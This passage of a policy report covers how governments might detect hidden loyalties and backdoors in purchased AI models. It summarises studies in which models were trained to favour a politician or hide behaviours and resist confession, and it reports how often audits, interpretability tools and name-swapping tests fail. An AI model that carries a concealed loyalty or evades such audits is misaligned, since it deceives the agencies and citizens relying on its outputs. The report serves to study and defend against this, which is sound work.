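An institution that buys a model can rarely see its training data. It can still test the model's behaviour, but Lamerton and Roger found that this works badly when testers don't know what to look for. They gave their simulated auditors different amounts of information and tried five techniques, including direct questions and attempts to make the model continue a half-written confession.

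| What the auditors knew | How often the five techniques exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| Also what kind of user activates the loyalty | 0% |
| Also whom the loyalty favours, but not what activates it | 0–17%, depending on the model and technique |

These figures come from 30 attempts per technique on each model, so they can't rule out a small success rate. With the politician's name, direct questions worked best. Against the models with more diluted training data, no technique succeeded more than about 3 percent of the time.

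An automated auditor that held longer conversations did little better until the researchers told it both the politician's name and what activated the loyalty. It then brought out the behaviour in 40 to 50 percent of its conversations with the three main models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers 70 percent of the time even before its loyalty training. Testers can therefore conclude little from a worrying answer until they have asked a comparable model the same questions, or asked the same model about other politicians.

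The researchers suggest testing combinations of possible beneficiaries and activating conditions. Testing 50 politicians under 200 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 200,000 conversations. They consider a full search impractical and would start with the most likely suspects.

The ministries can use an easier version of this test because they know whose interests are at stake in each decision. The transport ministry could run every tender twice, swapping the bidders' names the second time. If a bid scores 84 under one company's name and 79 under another's, the ministry should find out why. This would expose a backdoor that responded to the construction company's name. It would miss one that recognised the company by its address or its usual engineering methods, unless the ministry swapped those too.

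### Inspecting the model's internals

Auditors with access to the model itself can examine its internal calculations as well as its answers. In a 2025 exercise by Anthropic researchers, one team trained a model with a hidden objective, and other teams with different levels of access tried to discover it. According to Lamerton and Roger, methods that break the model's internal activity into recognisable concepts could recover the objective, while asking the model directly failed every time under realistic conditions.

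A larger test has since made the advantage of examining a model's internals seem less certain. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to disclose these behaviours when asked. An AI investigator questioned each model, with one additional tool at a time, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any of the guesses was right.

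The investigator succeeded 35.5 percent of the time using only ordinary chat, and 58 percent of the time with the best tool. That tool had another AI write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text instead of chat, and it didn't need access to the model's internals. Tools that used the internals helped somewhat with models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it and had weaker training against confessing. They made hardly any difference with models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, meant to make the model more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3 percent.

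Part of the problem was that the investigator sometimes had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. A human expert or a stronger AI might do better with the same tools. But allowing ten guesses was also generous, because a minister could not do much with an auditor's ten different theories about a model.

Comparing a model before and after additional training may be more promising. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on a narrow subject changes a model's internal activity even on unrelated text, and that researchers can use this difference to work out the subject. If a contractor had adapted a trusted model for a ministry, the ministry could compare the two versions in this way. The comparison would help less against the original developer, who might never have made a clean version. A loyalty mixed into a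 large and varied training run would probably leave fainter traces too.

Since no test can rule out a hidden loyalty, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend AI control, which means limiting and monitoring a model as if it might be compromised. Such limits do little against a slanted summary, so the ministries would still need to compare models and read some of the original documents.

### Evaluators inside the companies

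Outside experts could do more if they worked inside the companies that train the models. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

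If the agreement allowed it, an embedded evaluator could ask where a batch of training data came from, who approved it and why someone bypassed a review. A government that tests only the finished model can't do that. Evaluators who talk to staff may also hear doubts that nobody wrote down.

Six people can't follow everything that happens in a large company, though, and both arrangements are voluntary. An executive planning to train a secret loyalty into a model would try to keep it outside the agreed scope. Governments could make this harder by requiring such access in their contracts and choosing the evaluators themselves. But a government might want a model loyal to itself, so the evaluators should also be free to publish what they find about its requests.

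### The proposal to bar Chinese models

American lawmakers have focused on a model's country of origin. In June 2025 a bipartisan group introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would bar federal agencies from using AI from companies such as DeepSeek without special approval, according to MeriTalk. In July 2026 Senator Tom Cotton called for a ban that would also cover government contractors. Semafor quotes his warning that Chinese models may contain backdoors and that "auditing produces limited assurances".

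Private companies use these models too. In April 2026, the chairmen of two House committees began investigating with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). They are concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The chairmen acknowledged that such models can be capable, cheap and easy to customise in a letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026). Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that Airbnb replied that it relied overwhelmingly on American models and ran the few Chinese ones through approved US providers.

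On 20 November the House chairmen recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They also want the United States to build up its own open models, and warn that removing the Chinese ones later would take years. Congress has not made these recommendations law.

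There is a reasonable case for the ban in sensitive work. The Chinese government has considerable power over Chinese companies, and the experiments support Cotton's view that an audit can't show that a model is safe. An agency that waited for proof of a backdoor might get it only after the damage was done. Running the model on American servers, as Airbnb's providers do, keeps data away from the developer but doesn't change what the model learned.

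However, there is little public evidence of deliberate tampering, and CrowdStrike's result has other plausible explanations. Open weights also have a security advantage, because any researcher can inspect the model's internals, compare versions and keep testing the same copy for years. Customers of a closed American model usually can't do any of this. A ban would cost contractors money and, unless good American open models were available, might push some of them towards models that are harder for outsiders to examine.

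The ban would also be hard to define. Outlook India reports that Cursor's maker built its Composer 2 model from Kimi, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A contractor could use Composer 2 without knowing this, and any hidden behaviour in Kimi might have survived the additional training. A workable rule would have to cover models derived from Chinese ones and require suppliers to disclose which model they started from. It might also have to specify whether it covers American models trained partly on a Chinese model's answers.

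Barring Chinese models would not stop an American executive, or a foreign agent working at an American company, from planting a backdoor or secret loyalty, or prevent American developers from collecting poisoned web pages. Cotton's point about auditing also applies to American models. If federal agencies must refuse a Chinese model because nobody can prove it is safe, they should at least ask American suppliers for training records and run the name-swapping test on their models before using them to compare bids.
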